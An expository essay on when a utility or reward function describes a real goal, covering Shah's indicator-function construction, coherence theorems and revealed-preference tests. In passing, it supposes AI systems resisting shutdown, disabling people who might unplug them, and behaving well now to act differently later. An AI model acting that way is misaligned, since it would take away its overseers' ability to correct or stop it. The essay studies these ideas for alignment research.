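# What must be added to a utility or reward function before it describes a real goal

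## The problem: a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, philosophers to describe rational choice, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers to describe what a machine is trying to achieve. These descriptions often work well. For example, if someone knows that a strong chess program maximises a function worth 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, they can predict that it will beat an amateur, even if they can't predict any of its moves.

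For any behaviour, even that of a rock or a broken robot, one can write down a utility function that the behaviour maximises. A function that fits a system therefore doesn't show that the system pursues a goal. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed additions that would make the description informative. Some limit what the function may be about or how complicated it may be, others compare it with rival explanations, and others require the behaviour to have certain causes. The question matters for AI safety because some well-known arguments for the danger of advanced AI start from the claim that such a system will maximise a utility function, and conclude that it will pursue a goal in ways that harm everyone else.

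### The basic terms

The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum cleaner in a world with two locations, A and B. At each step the machine perceives where it is and whether the floor there is dirty. If the floor is dirty it sucks, and if the floor is clean it moves to the other location. A table of these responses is a policy, which is a rule that determines the action a system takes, or the probability of each action, in each situation. A situation can include the past as well as the present. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from histories to probabilities of the next action, where a history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. For example, after the short history "found A clean, moved right, found B dirty", the vacuum cleaner's policy is to suck.

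A Markov decision process (MDP) models a task with states, actions and transition probabilities, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The vacuum world has eight states, since the machine can be in either of two locations and each location can be clean or dirty. An MDP also has a reward function, which gives a number at each step, say 1 for every clean location. Reinforcement learning trains systems to make the total reward large, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. For example, an observer who watched the vacuum cleaner for an hour would probably guess that it earns reward for clean floors.

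The expected utility of an action with uncertain results is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Yudkowsky and alexei, in *Expected utility agent*, give the example of an action with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 20, a 25% chance of one worth 35 and a 25% chance of one worth 45. Its expected utility is 10 + 8.75 + 11.25 = 30.

Most of the problem comes from an ambiguity in these definitions: the "outcome" that receives a number may be the state of the world at one moment (both locations are clean) or a whole history (the machine sucked, moved right, then sucked again). A function over histories can reward the machine's actions regardless of their effect on the floor.

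### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says

The usual reason for expecting a rational agent to maximise expected utility is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each outcome with some probability, for example a 50% chance of X, a 20% chance of Y and a 30% chance of Z. The theorem assumes four things about the preferences:

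- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: an agent that prefers L to M still prefers L to M after someone mixes the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both.

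If the preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent prefers L to M exactly when the expected value of u is higher under L than under M. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

The theorem shows only that a short list of numbers can represent preferences an agent already has. With ten outcomes, a complete record of the agent's choices between pairs has 45 entries. If the agent is transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. If it satisfies all four axioms, ten numbers determine its choices among infinitely many lotteries. The axioms make the description much shorter, but they don't restrict which numbers go with which outcomes. An agent could assign the highest number to world peace or to a history in which it raises its left arm every eleven seconds.

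Coherence arguments give a reason to obey the axioms: they hold that an agent which does not act as if maximising expected utility will end up worse off by its own preferences. The standard example is a trader who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, strongly enough to pay a penny for each swap. If she starts with an apple, she will pay to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple, which leaves her with what she started with and three cents poorer.

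Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that if people could spot such a failure in a system much more intelligent than themselves, the system could spot it too and repair it. So a very capable system will look coherent to people, and they should model it as an expected utility maximiser. Many people then also conclude that the system will be goal-directed. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examines this further step. A companion piece from the group explains "goal-directed" as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". It is disputed whether anyone careful ever relied on the inference, but it was common enough among readers of the arguments to be worth refuting.

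### Shah's construction and the twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, published the refutation in 2018. Take any policy whatever, and define a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, and a system that does anything else collects less, so the policy maximises U. The same construction works for every policy, so every policy maximises some utility function. We can call a function of this kind an indicator utility function, because it indicates only whether the system did what the policy does.

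Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. It could be a random number generator wired to motors, with no model of the world and no calculation of better and worse, and few people would say it has a goal. The recipe still produces a utility function that the robot maximises perfectly. No one can exploit the robot as the fruit trader's partner exploited her, because it wouldn't pay a penny for anything. Shah also describes an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A, and an agent whose response to each history was chosen at random in advance.

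A robot that maximised the number of twitches in its lifetime could be dangerous, because it would have reason to guard itself against breakdown, secure a power supply and perhaps disable anyone who might unplug it. A random number generator attached to motors does none of this. If it breaks down at noon, the indicator function that fits its behaviour assigns maximum utility to breaking down at noon. Both utility functions are loosely about twitching, but only the one that counts twitches describes something that resembles a goal.

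The construction also defeats the case against the fruit trader, at least if her behaviour is the only evidence. She may rank whole histories and prefer the one in which she trades in a circle and pays three cents, in which case she has lost nothing by her own ranking. Or she may regard an apple she has just received for a banana as a different thing from the apple she held at the start. Philosophers of decision theory call this fine individuation of outcomes. They recognised before the AI debate that it threatens to make the axioms empty, because if no two occasions present exactly the same options, no series of choices can reveal circular preferences.

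Shah did not claim to have invented the trick. Daniel Dewey used it in 2011 to show that one can rewrite any agent as a utility maximiser. Leike and colleagues used a version to argue that a suitable reward function could in principle produce any behaviour a user wants. They let H be the set of histories in which an AI system behaves as intended, and defined a reward that the system receives, every few steps, if and only if its history is in H. They called the example trivial, and warned that a learned reward model might lack the capacity to represent such a function, or might need an unreasonable amount of data to learn it.

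In a related result, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for any policy in any MDP without a reward function, there is a reward function that makes the policy optimal. So the recipe doesn't depend on strange rewards for long histories. In the vacuum world, a reward of 1 for moving and 0 for sucking makes it optimal to shuttle between A and B forever and leave both dirty.

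### A correction

The construction, as Shah stated it, has a small flaw when a policy can end the task early. A researcher who co-wrote the 2018 reward-modelling paper pointed this out in reply to him.

Suppose a task lasts ten steps, and a robot's policy is to switch itself off at step 1. A policy has to cover every history, including those it never brings about, so let this one add that if the robot is somehow still running at step 2 or later, it twitches. Now simply sum the matching steps. A robot that obeys the policy switches off at once, matches one step and earns 1. A robot that disobeys at step 1 earns 0 for that step, but it is still running, and it can twitch as the policy prescribes for the nine steps that remain:

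- Obey: 1
- Deviate at step 1, then match: 0 + 9 = 9

The policy is not optimal for the function built from it. A system that maximised this function would refuse to switch itself off, because staying on would earn it more points for obedience.

The fix is to give a reward of 1 at a step only if the whole history up to and including that step matches the policy. Obeying still earns 1, and deviating at step 1 now earns 0 however faithfully the robot behaves afterwards. The fix works for any deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random, because a system gets nothing from its first departure onward, while following the policy would have earned at least 1 from that point. The reward that Leike and colleagues described already has this form, because it depends on whether the entire history belongs to H. Dewey's reward has this form too. Shah accepted the point and explained that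 he had been assuming a task that never ends, where every system has the same number of steps ahead of it and the simple version also works.

The repaired rule can still fail for random policies. Suppose a robot tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to twitch or switch off. A system that always twitches never departs from this policy, but it lasts longer and so gets more reward. We can solve this by replacing the rewards with penalties, so that any action the policy never takes scores −1 and every other action scores 0. The robot then totals 0, which is the highest possible score, but so do many other systems, including the one that always twitches. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* notes the same limitation in its own construction, where a deterministic policy is the only optimal one but a random policy ties with every policy that avoids the actions it avoids.

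None of this rescues the inference that Shah attacked. The correction changes which function fits, and some function still fits every policy.

### What follows and what does not

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a response to Shah, sets out the argument in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviours are goal-directed. A system may therefore maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The response accepts this as technically sound but maintains that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts likewise concludes that coherence is logically compatible with any history of behaviour, because the agent could always have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

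The second premise rests on intuition, since Shah did not define goal-directedness. Someone could reject it and say that the twitching robot's goal is to twitch just as it does. But "has a goal" would then apply to everything, including rocks, and would no longer support any conclusion about danger.

Shah gave another argument that something must be missing. In a deterministic universe, an AI system that predicted everything perfectly would never face a lottery, so most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would have nothing to apply to, leaving little more than transitivity. If the danger of AI followed from coherence alone, it would have to follow here just from the fact that a system which ranks X above Y and Y above Z also ranks X above Z, which is hard to believe.

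Adding the premise that the agent is intelligent doesn't help much either. A robot could contain a model of the world good enough to work out how to bring about almost any result, and still twitch, because nothing connects the model to its motors. Shah fully agreed that nobody would build such a robot on purpose. But that is a fact about the people who build machines, and an argument that relies on it no longer rests on the theorem alone.

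So the result refutes only the inference from coherence to goals. It gives no reason to think that actual AI systems lack goals, and Shah himself thought it likely that people would build systems that have them. Some critics reply that coherence arguments only ever claimed that if an agent pursues goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. Others reply that training makes systems care about outcomes. Both replies are compatible with the construction, because the first assumes a goal and the second adds a premise about how people make AI systems.

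The construction shows that the missing premise must come from somewhere else, but older examples disagree about where. *Intelligent Agents* observes that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when someone types in "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. It treats "agent" as a tool for analysis, so the only thing wrong with describing the calculator as choosing is that the description isn't useful. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that finds whatever appears blue and shoots it with a laser. It calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer" and says that the goal, if there was one, belonged to the government department that commissioned the program. The first judgement depends on whether the description is useful, and the second on what is inside the machine. The two tests can give different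 answers, since a goal might usefully summarize a program that doesn't contain one.

### Five tests for a definition

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers had written about goal-directedness, and derived five tests that a definition should pass. They said they did not necessarily share the intuitions behind the tests, but treated them as something like experimental data, which a definition should match in simple cases and may contradict elsewhere with good reason. The tests are best read as a record of what people expect "goal-directedness" to mean.

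The first requirement, which follows from Shah's lesson, is that goals must be a smaller set than all utility functions, or something else altogether, such as conditions that the system expresses in its own concepts. This excludes the indicator function by stipulation, but leaves open which others to exclude and the reason for excluding any of them.

A definition should also have explanatory value. It should come with a way of explaining systems by their goals, and the more goal-directed a system is, the more this explanation should improve on an account of its mechanism, by predicting behaviour more accurately or with less effort. This criterion draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in treating something as having beliefs and desires when doing so improves their predictions. A footballer's run towards the goal is easier to explain by her wish to score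 than by the motion of her atoms, while Newton's laws explain the ball's motion well. The indicator function does badly on this test because it is a copy of the policy, so anyone who can compute it can already predict the behaviour without it.

The third expectation is that a goal-directed system generalises, meaning that it adapts when its surroundings change. Psychologists have long used this to separate goals from habits. Habits are quick, automatic and inflexible, while goal-directed control is slow and takes effort but adjusts when the old routine stops working. Shimi, Campolo and Collman found no one who denied the link between goals and generalisation for systems with some minimum competence. The indicator function fails here too, because we can only find out what it rewards on a slope or under water by watching what the twitching robot does there.

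The fourth test, far-sightedness, says that the more goal-directed a system is, the longer the timescale of its goals should be. The reviewers found this idea almost everywhere in writing on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend) and hardly anywhere else. Dennett and the neuroscientists were willing to call a system goal-directed even if it looked only at immediate consequences. The alignment researchers' interest probably comes from the risks they study, such as a system that behaves well now in order to act differently later. There is reason to suspect that the test measures how much a goal matters for safety more than whether a system has one. Taken literally, the test is also easy to pass, because an indicator function can add up a robot's twitches over a thousand years. To exclude that case, the test has to use the timescale of the consequences a system acts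 to bring about.

The last test is competence, which the reviewers divided into two parts. First, a system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal. A poor chess player is trying to win just as much as a good one, and observers attribute the difference to what the two players know. Second, efficiency, meaning how directly a system moves towards its goal, should increase with goal-directedness. The reviewers had doubts about this second part. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, had proposed a design called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent of its actions instead of always taking the best. It is deliberately less efficient than a maximiser, but it may reach the goal in many of the same cases and doesn't obviously have less of a goal. The twitching robot is also perfectly efficient when measured against its own indicator function, so an efficiency score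 means little until someone has settled which functions count as goals.

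## Goals must be about outcomes, not actions or whole histories

The indicator utility function can fit any behaviour because it rewards a system for its actions. An obvious remedy is to say that a utility function describes a possible goal only if it assigns numbers to states of the world, such as a clean floor or a won game, and ignores the actions and history that led to them. Under a stricter version, the function can depend only on states at some later time, not on what happens before then.

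The rule fits what people usually mean by a goal, which is a result they could bring about in more than one way. If someone wants a clean floor and her vacuum cleaner breaks, she picks up a broom. A friend who knows her goal can predict this without having seen her use one. The indicator function can't be used to make that kind of prediction. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance a utility function predicts a policy, also excludes utility functions defined over a system's own actions.

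The standard examples also depend on this rule. The trader who pays three cents to get her apple back looks foolish only if an apple is worth the same to her however she got it. One reader objected to Shah that defenders of coherence arguments had never meant utility functions over arbitrary histories. Shah agreed, but replied that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to any set of outcomes, whether states or histories, so anyone who insists on states has added an assumption that rests on intuition.

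That leaves open whether the assumption, once added, does what people want from it.

### A robot with two rooms

Imagine a robot in a house with a left room and a right room. At each step it can stay or switch rooms, and it always switches.

Suppose first that reward depends only on the room. The robot collects a at every step it spends in the left room and b at every step it spends in the right room, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If it always switches, its discounted total from each starting point is:

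- From the left room: V(left) = a + γb + γ²a + … = (a + γb) / (1 − γ²)
- From the right room: V(right) = b + γa + γ²b + … = (b + γa) / (1 − γ²)

Switching is optimal in the left room only if being in the right room at the next step is at least as good as being in the left room, so V(right) ≥ V(left). Switching is optimal in the right room only if V(left) ≥ V(right), so the two totals must be equal. Their difference is (a − b) / (1 + γ), which is zero only if a = b. The robot's policy is therefore optimal only when both rooms are worth the same.

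For example, suppose the left room gives a reward of 1 per step, the right room gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A robot that starts on the left and always switches rooms gets a total discounted reward of about 5.3, while one that stays on the left gets 10.

Now suppose reward depends on the action, with 1 for switching and 0 for staying. The same robot gets a total reward of 10, and any robot that ever stays gets less. This reward function describes the robot's behavior perfectly, which was impossible before unless the robot was indifferent. But the description is useless, because saying that the robot wants to switch only repeats that it switches.

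The house allows four policies that choose without randomness and look only at the present room. If reward may depend on actions, each of the four is the unique best policy for some reward function. If it may depend only on rooms, they come apart:

- Go to the left room and remain there: optimal when a is at least b.
- Go to the right room and remain there: optimal when b is at least a.
- Always stay, whichever room it is: optimal only when a = b.
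- Always switch: optimal only when a = b.

Only the first two look like the behaviour of something that wants to be in a particular place. A robot that always stays remains in whichever room it starts in, so it shows no preference for either. In this small world, the restriction sorts the cases very well.

But the rule still allows a = b, and when the rooms are worth the same, all four policies are optimal. A constant function is a function of states, it is very simple, and it fits every behaviour in every environment. So the rule needs a second clause that excludes indifference, and there are several ways to write one.

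### Ruling out indifference

One writer on AI safety asked when an observer learns anything from the claim that something maximises utility. The writer proposed a condition on a class of utility functions together with the available actions. For every function in the class, those actions must systematically change how much expected utility the agent can still get. Constant functions fail because no action makes any difference under them. The class of all functions that give the two rooms unequal values passes, because the robot's choice decides whether it spends the next step in the better room.

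The condition explains why textbook economics feels informative. Students meet agents whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, or a quadratic function of it, and whose choices in the exercises always affect their wealth. The condition also shows that one extra free variable can be enough to make a utility function fit any choices. In the Allais paradox, a famous pair of choices between money lotteries, many people choose in a way that no utility function of money can represent. But if the two choices take place at different times, and the value of money can vary freely between them, every pattern of choices fits.

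The proposer called the condition necessary but not sufficient, and a class with one indicator function for each deterministic policy shows why it isn't sufficient. Under each function, following the policy keeps the full utility attainable and departing from it loses some, so the agent's actions do affect how much utility it can get. Yet every deterministic behaviour is still optimal for some function in the class. The condition rules out constant functions, but it can't replace the ban on rewarding actions.

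Economists met the problem of indifference much earlier, when they asked whether a shopper's purchases could show that she was maximising anything. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that the question is trivial without further restrictions, because a constant function accounts for any set of purchases. The usual restriction is local non-satiation, which means that close to any bundle of goods there is another that the shopper strictly prefers. She therefore can't be indifferent between all bundles, and she never leaves money unspent that could have bought her something better.

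This makes her behaviour testable. Suppose that in the first week apples cost £2 a kilogram and flour £1, and she buys 3 kg of apples and 1 kg of flour for £7. In the second week apples cost £1 and flour £2, and she buys 1 kg of apples and 3 kg of flour, again for £7. The second basket would have cost £5 in the first week, leaving her £2 to spare, so she must strictly prefer the first basket. But the first basket would have cost £5 in the second week, so she must also strictly prefer the second. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good can fit both preferences.

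The general version of this test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A shopper reveals that she prefers one basket to another if she buys it when the other costs no more, and the preference is strict if the other costs less. GARP forbids any chain of revealed preferences that returns to its starting point with at least one strict link. Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, establishes that for any finite record of purchases the following are equivalent:

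- Some locally non-satiated preference explains the record.
- The record satisfies GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, such that for every pair of purchases s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (what basket s costs at the prices of t, minus what basket t costs at those prices).
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains the record.

We can read uₜ as the utility of the basket bought at time t and λₜ as the utility an extra pound would add at that time. For the shopper above, the inequalities require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. This check is a linear programming problem, so a computer can run it on thousands of purchases.

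The surprising step is from the first statement to the last. Once economists exclude indifference, they can also assume a smooth-looking function with diminishing returns, because they could not detect the difference in any record of purchases. All the testable content comes from the modest assumption that something nearby is always better.

Excluding indifference matters, but so does Afriat's choice of outcomes, which are quantities of goods that the shopper can buy in any amount. (Dziewulski and colleagues note that if goods come only in whole units, someone who is maximising utility may violate GARP, because there may be nothing for her to spend her leftover money on.) If the economist counted apples in the first week and apples in the second week as different goods, the two purchases could never conflict. Nobody studying groceries would do this, but for an AI system there is no agreed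 list of goods to start from.

### The toy coherence theorem

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has long argued that the objection from indicator functions rests on a misunderstanding of coherence. In his view, the question to ask is whether a system maximises a utility function over specific things, particularly things far away in time, rather than over anything at all. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, one of his posts, explains the idea with a game. A player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it using a few permitted operations, such as adding 2. The score depends only on the final number. If the score equals the final number, holding 97 with one turn left is worth 99, because the player can add 2.

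In a game like this, the worth of a number at any turn must equal the worth of the best number the player can reach from it on the next turn. This is true however the final numbers are scored, so an observer who suspects that a player is working towards some final number can look for violations without knowing which one. If there are any, the player is not maximising any utility function over final numbers.

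The equation can rule out a table of values only if the intermediate turns score nothing. If each turn can have its own score, one can take any table, work backwards from the last turn, and set each score so that the equation balances. The same problem arose with the two-room robot, where free choice of rewards along the way made every pattern optimal for some choice of rewards.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, turned this into a theorem about behaviour. They assume a deterministic MDP, where the current state and action fix the next state, and a policy that can see the whole state and may also depend on the time. Reward depends only on the state at a final time T. They prove that some policies are optimal only if all final states have the same value, and that these are exactly the policies whose choices are inconsistent in a way that links all the final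 states together.

An inconsistency here means that at some time the policy can move to either A or B from each of two places, but chooses A from one and B from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice implies that A is worth at least as much as B, and the second implies the reverse, so A and B are worth the same. The robot that always switches rooms is inconsistent in this way at its last step, when it chooses right over left from the left room and left over right from the right room. For its policy to be optimal, both rooms must be worth the same as final states, and since there are only two, the values are uniform.

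The proof then extends such equalities to later states. Suppose the policy leads from hallway A to the kitchen and from hallway B to the garden. A hallway is worth as much as the best final state the robot can reach from it, and an optimal policy reaches that state. So if the two hallways are worth the same, the kitchen and the garden are too. If the garden is also worth the same as the attic, then all three are equal. When these equalities link every final state, all final states must have the same value.

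Circular choices also force outcomes to have equal value. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of a policy that picks a cookie over pizza, pizza over a carrot and a carrot over a cookie, which forces all three to have equal value. Conversely, if a policy's choices don't force all final states to have equal value, the policy is optimal for some non-uniform values. To show this, Wentworth and Lorell group together the final states that the choices do force to be equal. The choices between groups contain no cycle, so they can put the groups in order and use each group's position as its value.

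So the fruit trader's mistake has a counterpart that involves no trade, money or adversary. This answers the objection that nobody will actually exploit an incoherent machine. The result also holds approximately for a policy that is only nearly optimal, except that an inconsistency then forces two values to be close instead of equal. The argument doesn't need rewards to be restricted to a single final moment, either. When a reader asked about rewards at other times in the discussion under the theorem, the reply was that a few scattered rewards do no harm if they are separated by long stretches without any.

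The theorem is weaker than it may sound because its test is easy to pass. A robot that wanders aimlessly among ninety-nine rooms but never enters the hundredth is optimal for a function that equals 1 in every room except that one. The robot may want to avoid that room, but the theorem doesn't distinguish it from a system with a detailed ranking of all hundred. A better measure might count how many different values a policy can support, though Wentworth and Lorell don't propose one.

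The other weakness is the assumption that the policy observes the whole state, which almost no real system does. The paper says that randomness in the results of actions would be easy to add, but that uncertainty about the present state "completely destroys the proof", because it no longer makes sense to assign a value to earlier states. An agent that doesn't know where it is may have reason to go somewhere bad and come back, just to look around.

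Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that the theorem also excludes nothing if the system always starts in the same place and no two paths ever meet. Each final state then has exactly one path to it, so any path is the best way to reach wherever it ends. Another reader gave the example of a front door and a side door that both give access to Prize Room A and Prize Room B. Suppose a policy chooses A after entering by the front door but B after entering by the side door. If the state records which door the agent used, "in Room A from the front" and "in Room A from the side" are different states, and a utility function can fit this seemingly inconsistent policy by giving a bonus to the histories it prefers.

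A utility function can satisfy the rule and still reward actions. Suppose the two-room robot has an odometer on its wheels, the state includes the odometer reading, and utility is the reading at time T. The only optimal policy is then to always switch rooms, yet the function satisfies both clauses of the rule, since it depends only on the final state of the world and is not constant.

Byrnes answered that different paths in the real world can lead to the same state, at least as far as anyone can measure. Someone who cares what a historical ledger contains in 2050 can do as they please for decades and then break in and change it. Similarly, if the robot really cares about the odometer, it should lift its wheels off the floor and spin them when it gets the chance. An observer who sees it ignore that chance and go on changing rooms can conclude that the odometer was only a way of describing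 the action as an outcome. This test works only if the system can tamper with the record. Byrnes allowed that if the ledger were completely secure, a preference about its contents would be better described as a way to build an agent that cares about its whole path.

### Ngo's objection to both kinds of outcome

Five years before the theorem, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that coherence cannot be inferred from intelligence under either choice of outcome. He starts from the claim that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern preferences at one moment between options of which only one will ever happen. People who apply the axioms to AI talk about what a system does over time, so they need a new definition of coherence, and Ngo considers two.

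Under one definition, outcomes are complete states of the universe at an instant. A system is then coherent if all its choices are consistent with some utility function that gives each state a fixed value and adds the expected value of the best continuation. Under the other definition, outcomes are complete trajectories, or everything that happens from beginning to end. Everyone is coherent under the trajectory definition, including someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco.

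Under the state definition, the traveller seems to count as incoherent, as long as she could have stayed where she was. Ngo raises three difficulties with this definition. The mildest is that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. People's preferences change, sometimes because of blackmail or brain damage. Ngo is willing to set this difficulty aside for very capable systems, because the better a system is at achieving its goals, the more it loses if those goals change.

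Then there are reasonable goals that states can't capture. An author may hope to write a book so enduring that at least one person reads it every year for a thousand years. At no single moment does the world contain enough information to settle whether she has succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the case of a musician who wants to play a great song from start to finish, and who would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Many people's moral principles have this shape as well. (Reward functions that depend only on states have limits of their own as a way of specifying tasks.)

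The most serious problem is that the traveller never returns to the same state. When she gets back to San Francisco, she is older, the sun has moved, and she remembers the trip. The axioms allow her to value this new state more than the one she left. No two choices are ever between the same states, so no sequence of choices can reveal an inconsistency, and the state definition is as empty as the trajectory definition.

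People don't reason this way in daily life. If a man refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, his friends will say that he can't make up his mind, not that he prefers an ice cream together with the memory of having refused one. They ignore the memory because they don't think it matters, just as they ignore the exact pattern of static on a television screen. Ngo concludes that claims about coherence have content only when people first sort outcomes by the features that humans care about, and that the formal arguments no longer support those claims once people do this. Ngo would rather talk about goal-directedness and admit that it is partly subjective.

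In a note later added to the essay, Ngo doubts that the two definitions are useful but stands by the broad argument. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem fits this verdict quite well. It proves something about states, but only in a model where someone has already decided which states there are and which paths lead to the same one. That decision may be less arbitrary than Ngo makes it sound. A robot with no sensor for sunlight and no memory of its route can't treat two visits to a room differently because of the sunlight or the route, so its construction limits how finely it can divide the world. But an observer who has only its behaviour would have to guess at that limit.

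In a 2021 comment on Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Ngo made a similar complaint by comparing expected utility to health points in video games. Characters die when their health points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and they have an obvious connection with health, but a doctor couldn't design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points. Ngo thinks expected utility is likewise well defined in certain formal models but only loosely related to what goes on in a real agent. Adam Shimi, one of the three researchers who proposed the five tests for a definition of goal-directedness, agreed that a function that encodes one exact trajectory doesn't look like a goal. But he expected that the right restrictions, drawn partly from an understanding of how agents think, would leave a set of utility functions that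 captures most of what matters.

### When two outcomes count as different

The same difficulty arises in the philosophers' debate about fine individuation. In John Broome's best-known example, a man called Maurice chooses sightseeing in Rome over mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and staying at home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses the mountains over staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have climbed. His preferences seem to run in a circle. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains, so there are four outcomes instead of three and his preferences are not circular.

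Broome's rule limits such replies by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice can treat his outcomes as different if it is reasonable to care about avoiding cowardice. The fruit trader probably can't do the same, since it is hard to see why anyone should care about having briefly had a banana instead of an apple.

The rule lets the axioms exclude some preferences again, but it relies on a judgement about what is worth caring about. People who think reason places no limits on what to want can't accept that judgement, and James Dreier is among the philosophers who have examined how much of the theory they can keep when outcomes are finely individuated. If an agent's own preferences settle which outcomes differ, the agent can never be shown to violate the axioms, and any other way of settling it has to be specified.

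This is an older form of Ngo's difficulty, though Broome appeals to what it is rational to care about and Ngo to what people in fact treat as important. Broome's rule has an extra drawback as a test for goals in machines, because an AI system could have a goal that is absurd by any human standard, such as making as many heaps with a prime number of stones as possible. No sensible person has reason to care about the difference between a heap of 13 stones and a heap of 14, but that difference would guide everything the system did. Broome's rule would treat the two heaps as the same outcome, so it would fail to identify the system's goal.

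### Three hard cases

The rule against defining goals by actions or whole histories was meant to separate real goals from fake ones, and we can test it on a few borderline examples.

Suppose someone goes out for the evening because she enjoys dancing. If only the state of the world at midnight can have value, the rule excludes her goal as well as the twitching robot. If the state at each moment can have value, the rule allows her goal, since "she is dancing" is true of the world at every moment of the dance. But this version also allows the twitching robot. A description of the world at an instant includes how fast things are moving, so a reward for each moment at which the robot's arm is in motion depends only on states, and constant twitching maximises it.

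A contribution to the LessWrong discussion *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* describes a middle ground between scoring outcomes and scoring whole histories. A window slides over all of space and time, each view through it gets a score for how good it is, and total utility is the sum of those scores. If the window is the size of a person and the score is how happy the person inside it is, the sum is the total happiness that utilitarians want to maximise. A window a few seconds long could cover a dance step, and a longer one could cover longer patterns. The author whose book must find a reader every year could use a one-year window, but she would still need to penalise a gap heavily enough that no run of good years could make up for it. As the window grows to cover everything, it turns into a utility function over whole trajectories and constrains nothing. The window's size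 therefore sets how much history a goal may involve, but no particular size separates goals from non-goals.

Keeping a promise is harder to describe as an outcome, because its value lies in a relation between what someone said last year and what she does today. We could represent the promise in the present state, as a memory or a signed paper, and assign low utility to states that contain an unkept promise. This works in ordinary cases but fails when she can burn the paper and make everyone forget, because the function rates that as highly as keeping her word. A person who cares about her promises would refuse to do it. A comment under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes Bob, who wants to be out of debt eventually and also wants to act with honour all along. Both are goals, but only the first is about where he ends up. A definition of "goal" that rules out histories therefore excludes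 some things that people care about very much, and anyone who proposes it has to accept that or make exceptions.

The ban best handles Shah's agent that picks the action whose name begins with A. In the two-room house, suppose the programmer names the actions "alternate" and "remain". The agent switches rooms at every step. If the programmer renames them "move" and "abide", it never leaves the room it is in. The renaming changes nothing about either room, and the only reward on rooms alone that fits either pattern is a constant one. The dancer and the promise-keeper would behave the same if someone renamed their actions. That suggests a narrower rule, under which a goal may refer to actions but must not depend on their labels. But the twitching robot also satisfies this rule, since its motors turn the same way whatever anyone calls the movement.

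## The function must be simple or sparse

Limits on what a utility function may be about do not rule out the twitching robot. Another approach is to limit how complicated the function may be. Shah pointed towards this approach. He expected a system that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that somebody could find written in a program has to be fairly simple. The indicator function for an elaborate robot is not simple, since it is a copy of the robot's policy. Shah made an exception to his expectation for the agent that picks actions whose names begin with A.

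In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez judged simplicity relative to other ways of predicting the system. On this proposal, a system is goal-directed if the most efficient way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility, with some particular utility function and beliefs. Efficiency can mean saving time. Someone could predict a chess program's moves by working through its source code on paper, but it would be faster to ask what she would play to win.

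Efficiency can also mean a shorter description. Suppose someone has to send a friend a Python program that predicts what the twitching robot will do. The program could print "twitch" over and over. Or it could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the movement that scores best under a function that assigns 1 to whatever the twitches cause. The world-modelling program is much longer and predicts nothing extra. Fernandez expected the same result for a robot with a complicated twitch, or one that stops at a certain time, because the world-modelling program would have to contain those details too.

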